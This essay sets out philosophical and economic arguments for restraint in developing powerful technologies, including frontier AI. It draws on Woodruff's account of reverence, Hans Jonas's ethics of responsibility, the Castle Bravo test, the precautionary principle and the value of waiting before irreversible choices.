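# Technology with reverence: ethical arguments for restraint in developing powerful technologies

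## What it means to develop a technology with reverence

To develop a technology with reverence is to work on it with a felt recognition of human limits and respect for what one did not make or cannot control, and to be ready to exercise restraint. Restraint means choosing not to build, to build less, to build later or to share control, when one could do otherwise. Philosophers, religious thinkers and scientists have defended versions of this idea for nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence. "Technology with reverence" is a label for all of these positions, which have no founding text and do not form a single school. The people who hold them disagree about God, nature and how much risk is tolerable.

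A company that develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, might have to decide whether to train a more powerful model than the one it sells now. A single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and work on mathematics. These models are improving quickly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the big AI developers.

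The company could weigh expected harms against expected benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model would bring 100 units of benefit and carry a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm. The expected loss is 50, so the company should train the model. Now suppose that six more weeks of security work would lose 10 units of benefit through delay but halve the chance of disaster. The expected loss falls from 50 to 25, so the company should wait. But if a rival will train a similar model in those six weeks anyway, waiting removes less of the danger. If waiting reduces the expected loss by only 5 units instead of 25, the company should go ahead, so the decision depends entirely on the estimates.

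Someone at the same company could instead start by asking what a person who knows the limits of human foresight may do at all. The 1 in 200 figure is a guess about a kind of system that nobody has built before, and the people guessing want to build it. Nobody could undo the disaster, and most of those who would suffer it have had no say. None of this proves that the company must not train the system, but it gives much less weight to the rival's plans, which tipped the last calculation. Another company's willingness to risk other people's lives does not give this one permission to do the same. A defender of the calculation can answer that it can account for guesswork and irreversibility too, by using wider ranges and counting the harm as greater. That answer is fair as far as it goes, but permission is harder to include in the calculation.

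Anthropic faced a version of this choice in late 2026, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge mass of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay for Axios, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced Amodei's explanation. He says that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend, and that no incident forced the decision. Either way of reasoning could have led to the delay, and an outsider cannot tell from the delay alone which one did. The same difficulty will arise in other attempts to show that reverence had an effect.

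### Woodruff's account

Paul Woodruff, a philosopher at the University of Texas and a translator of Greek tragedy, set out to recover the idea of reverence in *Reverence: Renewing a Forgotten Virtue* (2001). The second edition (Woodruff, 2014) added chapters on the sacred and on compassion. The book's cases come largely from families, classrooms, armies and ancient poems, so applying it to engineers takes an extra step. A Greek myth that Woodruff retells in Y Magazine's *Renewing Reverence* helps with that step. Prometheus steals fire and technology for human beings, who would otherwise have died out, but they keep fighting and scattering until Zeus also gives them justice and reverence, which let them live together. Woodruff holds that reverence matters most where people have great power over others, and that its effect is "restraint in the use of power."

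Woodruff defines reverence as a "well-developed capacity to have the feelings of awe, respect, and shame" when those are the right feelings to have (quoted in *Reverence*, Quinn's 2002 review of his book). In a passage reprinted by Spirituality & Practice, he writes that awe is usually for something transcendent, respect is for other people, and shame is over one's own shortcomings. Bennion's review, also titled *Reverence*, quotes his account of how these feelings develop. A person first understands human limitations, then becomes able to feel awe at what lies outside human control, then to respect other people with their flaws, and then to feel ashamed when his or her own flaws go beyond the normal allotment. An engineer with this virtue would be capable of awe at what the work touches, would respect the people it affects, and would feel ashamed of having been careless with them.

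Awe needs an object, but Woodruff's requirements for it are modest. According to Quinn, Woodruff holds that a reverent person must believe in something that meets at least one of four conditions: human means cannot change or control it, experts do not fully understand it, people did not create it, or it is transcendent. The object need not be divine, perfect or frightening, so it could be God, nature, justice or the truth. Woodruff can therefore treat reverence as a virtue open to believers and unbelievers alike. The Christian Century notes that he counts environmental damage among the failures of reverence.

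The opposite of reverence is hubris, the Greek word for the arrogance of people who act as if they had no limits. Woodruff finds the same sequence across the Greek tragedies: success makes a leader arrogant, arrogance blinds him, and he makes an error that brings catastrophe on his people as well as himself. The danger is therefore greatest after a run of victories, which should concern any industry in the middle of one. Greek writers called reverence *hosiotēs* or *eusebeia*. In China, the Confucian tradition had *li*, the ceremony and respect of everyday life. Woodruff told McKay, in *The Forgotten Virtue of Reverence*, that the two cultures needed reverence for different reasons. Athenian democrats used it to tell a leader from a tyrant. In the steep hierarchy of imperial China, ceremony reminded the emperor, whose title was Son of Heaven, that there was something above him.

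Critics have doubted that all this describes one virtue. The reviewer for Carnegie Council's *"To Be Read" Book Review Column* (2002) finds that awe plays little part in Woodruff's examples, which mostly show people remembering or forgetting their limits, and concludes that the virtue is humility. Woodruff had resisted that word, telling McKay that people often preach humility to those they want to bow down, and that a great soul can be reverent without being abject. The reviewer has a point about the examples. Still, humility concerns oneself, and a person could be modest about his talents while caring nothing for a forest or a stranger. Respect for things one did not make must have another source, and awe is a plausible one.

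Woodruff thinks reverence is the same everywhere, just as courage is the same whoever shows it. Quinn doubts that this is true even of courage. He cites the Buddhist monks who burned themselves to death in protest against the government of South Vietnam, acts that many Americans could not see as virtuous at all. He suggests that reverence may be a family of related traits. If he is right, an American and a Chinese developer could both act reverently and still expect quite different things of each other.

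### A virtue, a rule and a calculation

A rule forbids or requires a particular act. Woodruff's example is "never tell a lie", which breaks down when the Gestapo asks where the refugees are. A virtue concerns how a person acts and decides. Woodruff calls this way of thinking adverbial, since a brave person is one who lives bravely, as far as possible, and sometimes fails. He also thinks rules have little power to motivate people, whereas feelings do motivate them. Self-control is a poor substitute in his view, because it works against what a person wants, while cultivating reverence gradually changes what they want. On this account, a developer who longs to release a model and holds back only because the legal department insists is showing restraint but not reverence.

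Woodruff's answer to Marshall in *What Trump Forgot* shows how reverence differs from calculation. In the example, someone finds a wallet full of large bills. The money would do more good fighting malaria than in the owner's pocket, so a theory that always demands the most good would seem to require donating it. Woodruff says the finder should return the wallet. He thinks people should do the most good they can, but only within their other obligations, which come first.

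This flexibility has a drawback, because a virtue provides no procedure for settling disputes. Sanders, in *A portrait of reverence*, regrets that Woodruff never discusses what happens when people's reverence clashes, as it does over abortion or experiments on animals. It can also clash over AI. One engineer, out of respect for the sick, wants to hurry a model that may find cures, while another, out of respect for everyone the model might harm, wants to wait. Woodruff's account explains why they should listen to each other, but not how to decide who is right.

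### What reverence is not

Good risk management can resemble reverence, but it usually takes for granted that the product will exist. A careful company tests its product, estimates what could go wrong and pays to make it less likely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes close to this position. He argues that the size of the danger depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, so the question was always how to build it as well as whether to, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as a belief in operational excellence plus a moderate amount of caution. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Two risk managers could disagree this much,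 because the dispute is about how long the safety work takes. Someone with reverence would still ask whether to build the technology after the safety work is done, or would doubt that a company may accept such a risk on behalf of everyone else. Amodei acknowledges such concerns, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also finds it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's systems have the maturity to wield the power they are about to receive.

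Fear also differs from reverence, although a reverent person may well be afraid. Fear can push a developer forward as easily as it can hold one back. Part of Amodei's case against a pause, for example, is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Sargeant (2026), in *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, points out that the builders of the tower of Babel in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* likewise act from fear as well as pride. Fear normally fades once the danger has passed, but awe and respect can remain, so a reverent person could object to a perfectly safe technology. Even the philosopher Hans Jonas, who gave fear a central place in his ethics, doubted that it could restrain the greatest powers without some sense of the sacred.

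Reverence also does not require hostility to technology. In Woodruff's myth, people keep the fire. Bennion stresses that knowing one's limits is compatible with striving hard and with amazing accomplishments, and Sargeant reads the encyclical as a call to take the right risks, quoting the pope's wish that people not be afraid to get their hands dirty. An editorial in the Canadian Muslim Journal, *Humility or Hubris* (2026), welcomes the good that technology brings but also warns against knowledge without humility. These writers object to a way of building technology. Some will also object to particular machines, but they need further arguments for that.

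The most damaging mistake is to confuse reverence in developing technology with reverence for technology itself. Pollock, Bell and Barbier, in *In Tech We Trust*, argue that modern people treat technology as a god with moral authority over their choices. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes an extreme case, the thought experiment Roko's Basilisk, in which a future superintelligent machine tortures everyone who failed to help bring it into existence. Anyone who believed this would have to build the machine as fast as possible. Religious critics call such awe without restraint idolatry.

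The largest AI models meet one of Woodruff's four conditions for deserving reverence, because experts do not fully understand them. But Woodruff also told Marshall that flags and constitutions are "flawed human products" and deserve no reverence, and an AI model is surely a flawed human product too. Its builders may properly stand in awe of whatever it affects that they did not make, beginning with the people who will live with it.

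### Four forms of restraint

A developer who decides to hold back can refuse to build a technology at all, limit it, delay it or share control of it. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) discusses an open letter, with AI pioneers among its supporters, that calls for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Such a prohibition is partly a refusal and partly a delay. Signing the letter is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a project of one's own.

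Limiting means building less than one could. One of the principles Amodei proposes for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human work. Companies could still develop AI under such a law, but they could not let that process run freely.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is tiny compared with Lifland's estimate of many years. The value of a delay depends on how people use the time, and Amodei at least names two uses for it, improving the model's alignment and better securing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

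Sharing control means giving others a say in what happens next. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly the same access as an employee. This is a start, though access without the power to stop anything gives outsiders knowledge more than control. Lifland wants to go much further, with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown that includes China. Under such a deal, no single company or country would set the pace of development.

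### From attitude to effect

Rabbi Jonathan Sacks summarizes the case for restraint in *Reverence, Responsibility and Restraint*, a passage from his book *The Dignity of Difference*. He writes that the great faiths teach people to revere creation, to answer to those who will live after them, and to hold back, because "not everything we can do, should we do." Getting from reverence to restraint takes several steps. Someone who feels reverence has to turn it into a reason that people without the feeling can examine and reject. The reason has to become a rule definite enough that others can tell when someone has broken it. An institution then has to apply the rule even when that means losing money or a lead over a rival. Only then can reverence affect how, when or whether someone builds a machine. The argument from reverence to restraint can fail at any of these steps, and a failure at one does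 not show that the others were unsound.

An institution may also produce some of the attitude it depends on. Bennion retells Woodruff's story of an American company commander in Vietnam who wore a red bandana and let his men call him Organ Grinder. His successor refused to let the lieutenants speak to him until they had cut their hair and looked like soldiers again. Woodruff thought that men who carry guns and dress as bandits may find it easier to behave as bandits, and that people who hold weapons on society's behalf need more ceremony than others do.

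Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks has most of the elements of developing a technology with reverence. Amodei gives a reason for it, the need for better security and alignment, and says the next generation of models must meet a higher standard before training. What he felt is a private matter. The weak point is the institution, because Anthropic both set the requirement and decides when it has met it.

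## Hans Jonas's argument from power that exceeds foresight

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) offered a reason for restraint that people can assess without feeling reverence. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that human beings can now do far more than they can foresee, and that this gap is a reason to hold back. He gave the argument as a lecture to scholars of religion in Los Angeles and published it in 1973. Jonas was a German Jew who had studied under the philosopher Martin Heidegger. According to *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), Jonas left Germany in 1933, while Heidegger joined the Nazi party. Jonas later fought in the British army and eventually settled in New York.

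### What earlier ethics took for granted

Jonas thinks that all earlier ethics rested on three unstated premises: the human condition does not change; people can readily work out from it what is good for human beings; and human action has a limited range, so human responsibility does too.

Jonas illustrates the world that these premises suited with a chorus from Sophocles's *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. Men cross the winter sea, trap birds and plough the Earth year after year, yet the Earth remains "deathless" and "unwearied". Since nobody could do nature lasting harm, how people treated it raised no moral question. Ethics dealt with people who were alive at the same time and usually close by, as in the command to love one's neighbour. Acting well took no expert knowledge, and Kant could claim that an ordinary mind was as likely to find the right course as any philosopher.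 People did not blame anyone for the remote effects of a well-meant and well-considered act.

Jonas presents this account in broad terms. Carvalho (2020), in *Hans Jonas e o giro empírico da filosofia da tecnologia*, observes that people strongly affected their environment long before modern technology. Carvalho considers the present different because life on the whole planet is threatened, and Jonas's argument depends only on this difference.

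### Why ignorance is a reason to hold back

Modern technology lets people affect the whole globe and the distant future, which makes them responsible for the entire biosphere. Many of the effects are irreversible, and they accumulate. One car journey has no measurable effect, but billions of them change the atmosphere, so later drivers set out in a different climate from the first. Jonas concludes that people keep entering unprecedented situations where experience cannot guide them. The human condition can no longer be assumed to be fixed either, because technology has begun to alter human beings themselves. He mentions longer lifespans, drugs and implanted electrodes that control behaviour, and genetic engineering.

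If actions reach this far, people have a duty to know where they lead. But the knowledge needed to predict what a technology will do lags behind the knowledge needed to build it, so nobody can fully meet that duty. Jonas concludes that people must at least recognise their ignorance and let it govern what they do. He calls for a new kind of humility, based on the excess of people's power to act over their power to foresee and judge, whereas the old kind was based on how little they could do. A wise person might know which of the new powers to use, but since people lack that wisdom, Jonas recommends restraint as the "second best".

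Jonas's argument for restraint depends on irreversibility as well as ignorance. Ignorance alone is not enough, because people who cannot predict what a machine will do do not know whether it will cause harm or what would be lost by not building it. If they can correct their mistakes, ignorance is a reason to experiment and observe the results, but they learn from an irreversible mistake too late to use the lesson. The argument is therefore strong for technologies with large and permanent effects and weak for those with small, reversible ones.

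Jonas also doubts that developers will stop voluntarily. "If nothing succeeds like success," he writes, "nothing also entraps like success." Each success rewards the abilities that produced it and creates new machinery that takes the same abilities to manage.

### An imperative that Kant's test cannot yield

Jonas proposes a new imperative for this situation. In its positive form, it requires that the effects of people's actions be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", and in its negative form, that they not be "destructive of the future possibility of such life". "Genuine" rules out a future in which people survive as pacified creatures, but the lecture never defines the word, so two people could both accept the imperative and still disagree completely about a drug that removes aggression.

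Under Kant's categorical imperative, people must act only on principles they can will as universal laws without contradiction. A lying promise fails this test because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them. But every member of a generation could consistently adopt the principle of living as well as they can and leaving nothing behind, even though the line of generations would then end. Jonas points out that sacrificing the present for the future involves no contradiction either, so logic alone cannot settle which to choose. The claim that the line ought to continue therefore needs a basis other than consistency, and he says its ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical".

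A defender of Kant could extend his other formula, which forbids treating people merely as means, to people not yet born, although Jonas counts it among the maxims made for contemporaries. The formula would then forbid poisoning the water those people will drink, but it still would not require that there be any such people, which is the duty Jonas wants to establish.

Unlike Kant's imperative, Jonas's does not rest on logical consistency, and he admits that anyone can will the present good at the expense of the future without contradicting himself. Jonas also addresses mainly governments rather than individuals, as Kant did, because only collective action has effects on the scale that concerns him. He sees a political obstacle here, since representative governments answer to living voters and, in his words, "the non-existent has no lobby".

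### What is left of the sacred's veto

Near the end of the lecture, Jonas says he is stuck. Modern science gave people their new powers, but it also led them to see nature, and then themselves, as having no value apart from what someone happens to want. This weakened the foundations for any norms on using those powers. He wonders whether any ethics can cope with these powers without "the category of the sacred". Fear can restrain people from dangers close enough to hit them, but it does little about distant ones, especially when the first steps look harmless. "Only awe of the sacred with its unqualified veto", he writes, does not depend on calculations about danger. Yet he immediately adds that ethics can no longer rely on religion and must rest on reason. He argues that ethics has to exist with or without faith, because people act and something must govern their actions.

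That last step establishes a need but does not show how to meet it. Jonas acknowledged this, remarking that "urgency is no promise of success".

The veto Jonas gives up required no estimate of consequences, and doubt about the consequences did not weaken it. A person who holds a forest sacred does not ask how likely it is that felling the trees will cause a drought. A secular ethic can keep part of this veto by forbidding people to gamble with certain things at any odds. But such a prohibition binds only those who accept its premise that there ought always to be a world with human beings in it, and Jonas concedes that this premise cannot be demonstrated. Someone also has to forecast whether a given machine endangers humanity to decide whether the prohibition covers it. Believers can still apply the full veto to their own conduct, but they cannot expect a government of mixed convictions to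 obey it.

### The heuristics of fear

Jonas gave his answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He had judged fear too short-sighted to protect distant generations in the lecture, but in the book he proposes to educate it. In the main passages, quoted in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), he argues that people have first a duty to imagine what their technology might do in the long run, and then a duty to let the thought move them. He wants this fear to be a deliberate attitude, unlike the fear that seizes a person facing violent death.

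This "heuristics of fear" is partly a way of discovering what we value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," Jonas writes, so moral philosophy should consult our fears before our wishes. His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Readers who recoil from its contented, engineered population learn something about what they value in human life, even if the novel is a poor prediction.

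Jonas also uses the heuristics of fear as a rule for decisions. When the stakes are ultimate and forecasts disagree, he argues, people should give "the prophecy of doom" priority over "the prophecy of bliss". He bases this rule on the axiom that the existence or essence of humanity must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". The rule is much harder to justify than the use of fear to discover what we value. A reader may learn what he cares about from a horrifying story, but it does not follow that governments should act as if the story were likely.

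Carvalho sets out Jonas's reasons for the rule. Most experiments fail, which is tolerable when the stakes are small. Evolution works in small steps and never risks everything, whereas technology takes enormous steps. Technical developments also gather momentum, which leaves less time to correct them. Finally, evolution has given humans the capacity for truth, judgement and freedom, which Jonas regards as an infinite good that people could lose. He replies to those who call this pessimism that the real pessimists are people who think so little of what exists that they would risk all of it for an improvement.

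Jonas's argument depends mostly on the appeal to an infinite good, since without it a large enough benefit might justify a small risk. That appeal also brings back much of what Jonas had said ethics must do without. Carvalho reports that Jonas asks for gratitude and piety as well as fear.

Jonas concedes that his forecasts will be weak guides for politicians, because anyone can reply that a possible disaster may equally well not happen. The philosopher Bernard Sève, whom Carvalho discusses, also objects that people can reasonably anticipate a danger only if it resembles something they have experienced or follows from it by known causes. Otherwise they are inventing it. Sève would limit the heuristics of fear to dangers that meet this condition, but this excludes the wholly new threats that Jonas most wanted to catch. The limit seems right for the decision rule, since otherwise anyone could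 block anything by imagining a catastrophe.

Dinneen reports the common view that the book laid the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, though Jonas never names the principle. Jonas foresaw that people would mock forecasters when the disasters they predicted did not happen. He answered that if the warning had prevented the disaster, "to have been wrong may be their merit".

### Castle Bravo

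Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, shows how far power can exceed foresight. According to Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the equivalent of 6 million tons of TNT, but got 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Department's threat reduction agency, report that about 665 islanders received excessive radiation. The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of them later died, though Wellerstein notes a dispute over whether radiation or the treatment killed him.

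The usual explanation for the error is that the designers counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to react and wrongly assumed that the lithium-7 would not. Wellerstein gives this account, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to a misjudgement of the lithium fuel. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, and their modern calculations show that lithium-7 added little to the explosion. Colleagues at the rival Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. The old explanation was plausible because the estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect errors in how the designers modelled materials under extreme conditions,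 but they say the real reason may never be fully understood.

Seventy years later, the laboratory that built the bomb still cannot explain why it was more than twice as powerful as planned. This is good evidence for Jonas's claim that people can build things whose effects they cannot predict.

But the test also exposes a weakness in Jonas's remedy, because the planners had already given the bad forecast priority when preparing for the size of the explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet report that eleven days before the test, the designers had calculated an upper limit of 15 megatons that safety planning should allow for. The task force based its protection of people on this maximum. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion, which may have saved lives.

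The islanders suffered from a different failure. Fallout landed on inhabited islands that the planners had left outside their sector of possible fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the expected yield, because a later 7-megaton test produced a cloud of nearly the same height. They also reject the common claim, which Wellerstein repeats, that the wind shifted. Some of the ignorance was avoidable, since Wellerstein says the Americans generally did not map the fallout downwind of their Marshall Islands tests before Bravo. A rule that favours the worst forecast protects people only from dangers that someone has studied.

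Because Bravo was an experiment that needed many instruments, the task force fired it on a reef instead of a barge in deep water, and the coral debris increased the local fallout. Jonas's duty to know and his duty to hold back can conflict when the only way to learn a dangerous action's effects is to take it. His axiom would not have forbidden the test, since one test did not put humanity's existence at stake, so protecting the islanders required a more ordinary rule.

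### From living nature to duty

Jonas still needed a reason why humanity ought to continue, and he looked for it in biology. Unlike a stone, an organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to go on existing. For Jonas, this means every living thing has at least one purpose, to go on living. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, he then argues that because human beings clearly have purposes and evolved from the rest of nature without a break, purpose must belong to nature in some degree. Where there are purposes, things can go well or badly, so he concludes that nature contains value.

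For Jonas, value becomes duty when a vulnerable being comes within someone's power. His model is the newborn child, whose parents must meet its needs even though they did not choose this duty and cannot decline it. Human technology has now put all life in a comparable position. Because only human beings can take responsibility, their first duty is to ensure that humanity continues to exist. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes Jonas as saying that the first object of responsibility is the possibility of responsibility in the world.

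The best-known objection is that no description of what is can establish what ought to be. Jonas replies that this holds only if we already assume that nature contains no value, an assumption he thinks philosophers borrowed from natural science. The reply has some force, but rejecting that assumption does not prove that nature contains value. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks that Jonas's account is about value from the start, so it risks being circular rather than slipping by accident from fact to value. Bertrand also finds religious thinking in Jonas's metaphysics, which was supposed to do without it, for instance when Jonas imagines a faint inwardness scattered through all matter.

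There are simpler doubts as well. Purposes might have first appeared with living things, with no trace of them in what came before, just as water is wet although no single molecule is. A second doubt is that a malaria parasite strives to live as surely as a child does. Its striving shows that something matters to the parasite, but that gives the child's parents no reason to spare it.

Jonas was less confident than his system suggests. In an endnote that Dinneen points out, he admits that the axiom on which the argument rests "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". Most people do prefer a world with purposes to one without. For them the practical argument still holds even though the proof fails, because anyone who already thinks humanity should continue has reason to be careful with irreversible powers. Jonas offers little to persuade someone who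 does not care whether humanity continues.

### Technophobia, artefacts and tyranny

Some critics have called Jonas a technophobe. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis, whose case Carvalho examines, cites as evidence an interview in which Jonas was asked what research he would recommend to scientists. Jonas admitted that he was unprepared for the question and had so far looked only for places to say no or urge caution. Carvalho answers that Jonas regards technology as capable of good and evil and wants an ethics for people who will go on living with it. Dinneen reports that Jonas defended himself with Aristotle's advice that people should lean against the fault they are more inclined to commit, since he thought his age was inclined to reckless hope. That justifies his emphasis on caution, but it leaves developers without guidance on what to build.

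Achterhuis belongs to what he named the "empirical turn" in the philosophy of technology, along with the American Don Ihde and Ihde's followers. They complain that Jonas writes about Technology as a single force and neglects actual devices. For Ihde, no technology exists "in itself", since the same object can have different meanings and uses in different cultures. Peter-Paul Verbeek, who develops Ihde's approach, gives the example of fetal ultrasound, which makes the fetus a patient before birth and confronts parents with decisions about serious illness that earlier parents never had to make. A general theory of technological power would miss this. Carvalho replies that Jonas knew technology shapes daily life, and that the heuristics of fear depends on the detailed knowledge that Ihde's school collects. This is a sensible way to combine the two approaches, but it concedes much of the criticism.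 The choice between a reef and a barge mattered a great deal at Bikini, and a reader would not learn to ask about it from Jonas's account of modern power.

The political objection is more serious. In the book, Jonas considers whether an ecological emergency might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny", and whether rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good. Kerry Whiteside, a critic whom Dinneen answers, concludes that Jonas's reasoning leads to authoritarian government, and objects that Jonas compares real democracies with an idealised communism. Dinneen reads these passages as an application of the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas describes the tyranny so that people will limit themselves while they are still free to choose. Jonas's hope that "the grim truth can also inspire" gives this reading some support. But Jonas also wrote that the solution should come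 "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which sounds like more than a warning. Also, if Dinneen is right, readers have to guess which of Jonas's forecasts he believed and which he meant only to frighten them, and that is a poor basis for public trust.

Gilbert Hottois, another critic in Carvalho, traces the danger to Jonas's philosophy itself. He argues that an absolute image of humanity creates an absolute responsibility to protect it, which in turn requires absolute power. He would keep the heuristics of fear as a practical tool but drop the claim to know a human essence that people must preserve. Jonas's complaint that the unborn have no vote is still a good one, but rule by experts would not solve the problem, because experts disagree too. Hottois wants experts to explain their findings to the public, including the contradictory ones, and thinks they should have no special role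 beyond that.

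## Irreversible harm and when waiting is worth its cost

Much of the case for restraint can be made on costs and benefits alone, without Jonas's metaphysics or any sense of the sacred. There is reason to hesitate before doing something irreversible because we may learn something next year that we would have wanted to know today. Regulators developed this idea into the precautionary principle, while economists used it to calculate the value of waiting. The calculation is more useful because it also shows when waiting is a mistake.

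### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or permanent environmental damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective precautions. This weak form of the principle removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a government may still do nothing because acting would cost too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what the principle should prevent. Regulators often disregarded the danger to the lungs because it hadn't been proved, and by the time it was, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

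In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger form of the precautionary principle. Their statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even a minor or reversible one. It also shifts the burden of proof from the public to those proposing an activity, who must show that it is safe.

How much the Wingspread rule demands depends on the standard of proof. Some environmentalists want an activity to wait until science shows that the damage will not occur, which no developer could show. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that the rule requires certainty, and says that proponents must show safety only up to some threshold. The rule also gives companies a reason to study their products, which they may prefer not to do if they can sell until someone proves harm.

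Both critics and developers of advanced AI would struggle to prove their case. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives three reasons why it is hard to prove in advance that a superintelligent system would be catastrophic. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not require superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And those who could describe a route hesitate to publish it. Critics who carry the burden of proof will therefore tend to lose, however dangerous the technology is. The first reason also makes safety hard to prove, because developers cannot test for strategies that no human has thought of. A very strict burden of proof on either side would therefore decide the matter before anyone had looked at the evidence.

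### Sunstein's objection and Gardiner's reply

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form as a truism, but a useful one, because companies sometimes demand proof of harm before they will accept any regulation. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each option can cause harm. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency feared that expensive limits on arsenic in drinking water would close local water systems and drive people to private wells containing even more arsenic.

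Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and forget that safety rules have side effects.

The objection succeeds against a principle that covers every possible harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower one in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using a decision rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule maximin is far too timid. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applies it only under four conditions, the first three of which come from the philosopher John Rawls:

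- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee.
- The options that maximin rejects could end in a way they cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic.

Most of Sunstein's dilemmas fail the second condition. A patient waiting for a drug cares a great deal about the possible gain, so Gardiner's rule does not apply and cannot contradict itself. The rule therefore leaves many hard cases open. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also denies that the rule matches people's intuitions about precaution, and finds a better match in a collection of practices from navigation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to avoid the paralysis, proposed by the philosopher Daniel Steel. He requires that no version of the principle recommend a precaution that it would also forbid, and that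 regulators choose the cheapest of the remaining precautions.

The second condition also causes the most trouble when the rule is applied to advanced AI. Someone who is content with the world as it is would lose little by giving up superintelligence. But a person with a fatal disease will die without some new treatment, and might survive if superintelligence produced one. Gardiner's rule cannot settle the dispute between them, but it does show that they disagree about how much the possible gains matter.

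### What waiting can buy

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out why irreversible choices need special treatment. Suppose a government can build on wild land now or later, but cannot restore the land once it has built. A comparison of average costs and benefits will favour building too often, because it leaves out the value of keeping the choice open while the government may still learn something relevant. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. Even someone with no aversion to risk should count it.

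In an invented example, a developer can build a system now that has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 5% chance of doing irreversible harm of 1,000. The expected value is 95 minus 50, or 45, so by an ordinary calculation the developer should build. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a safe system to 90, but lets the developer test the system and cancel it if the test reveals danger.

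| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 45 |
| Wait, with a perfect test | 85.5 |
| Wait, with a test that catches half of the dangerous cases | 60.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 35.5 |
| Never build | 0 |

A safe system contributes 85.5 (0.95 times 90) in every case of waiting. The perfect test removes the whole expected harm of 50, and the weaker test removes 25 of it. These reductions are the quasi-option value. Delay lowers the expected benefit by 9.5, so waiting is worthwhile only if the test catches more than 19 per cent of the dangerous cases (9.5 divided by 50).

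This assumes the test never flags a safe system as unsafe. If the weaker test also flagged more than about 18 per cent of safe systems, the developer would do better to build immediately.

If nobody learns anything during a delay, the delay is a loss, because the developer takes the same risk a year later for a smaller benefit. Better safeguards can also justify a delay. If the year's work made half of the dangerous systems safe, waiting would be worth 62.75, slightly more than with the weaker test, because the developer could use the repaired systems. A test has no value if the developer will build the system regardless of the result. People who call for a moratorium should therefore say what they would do with the time and which findings would change their minds.

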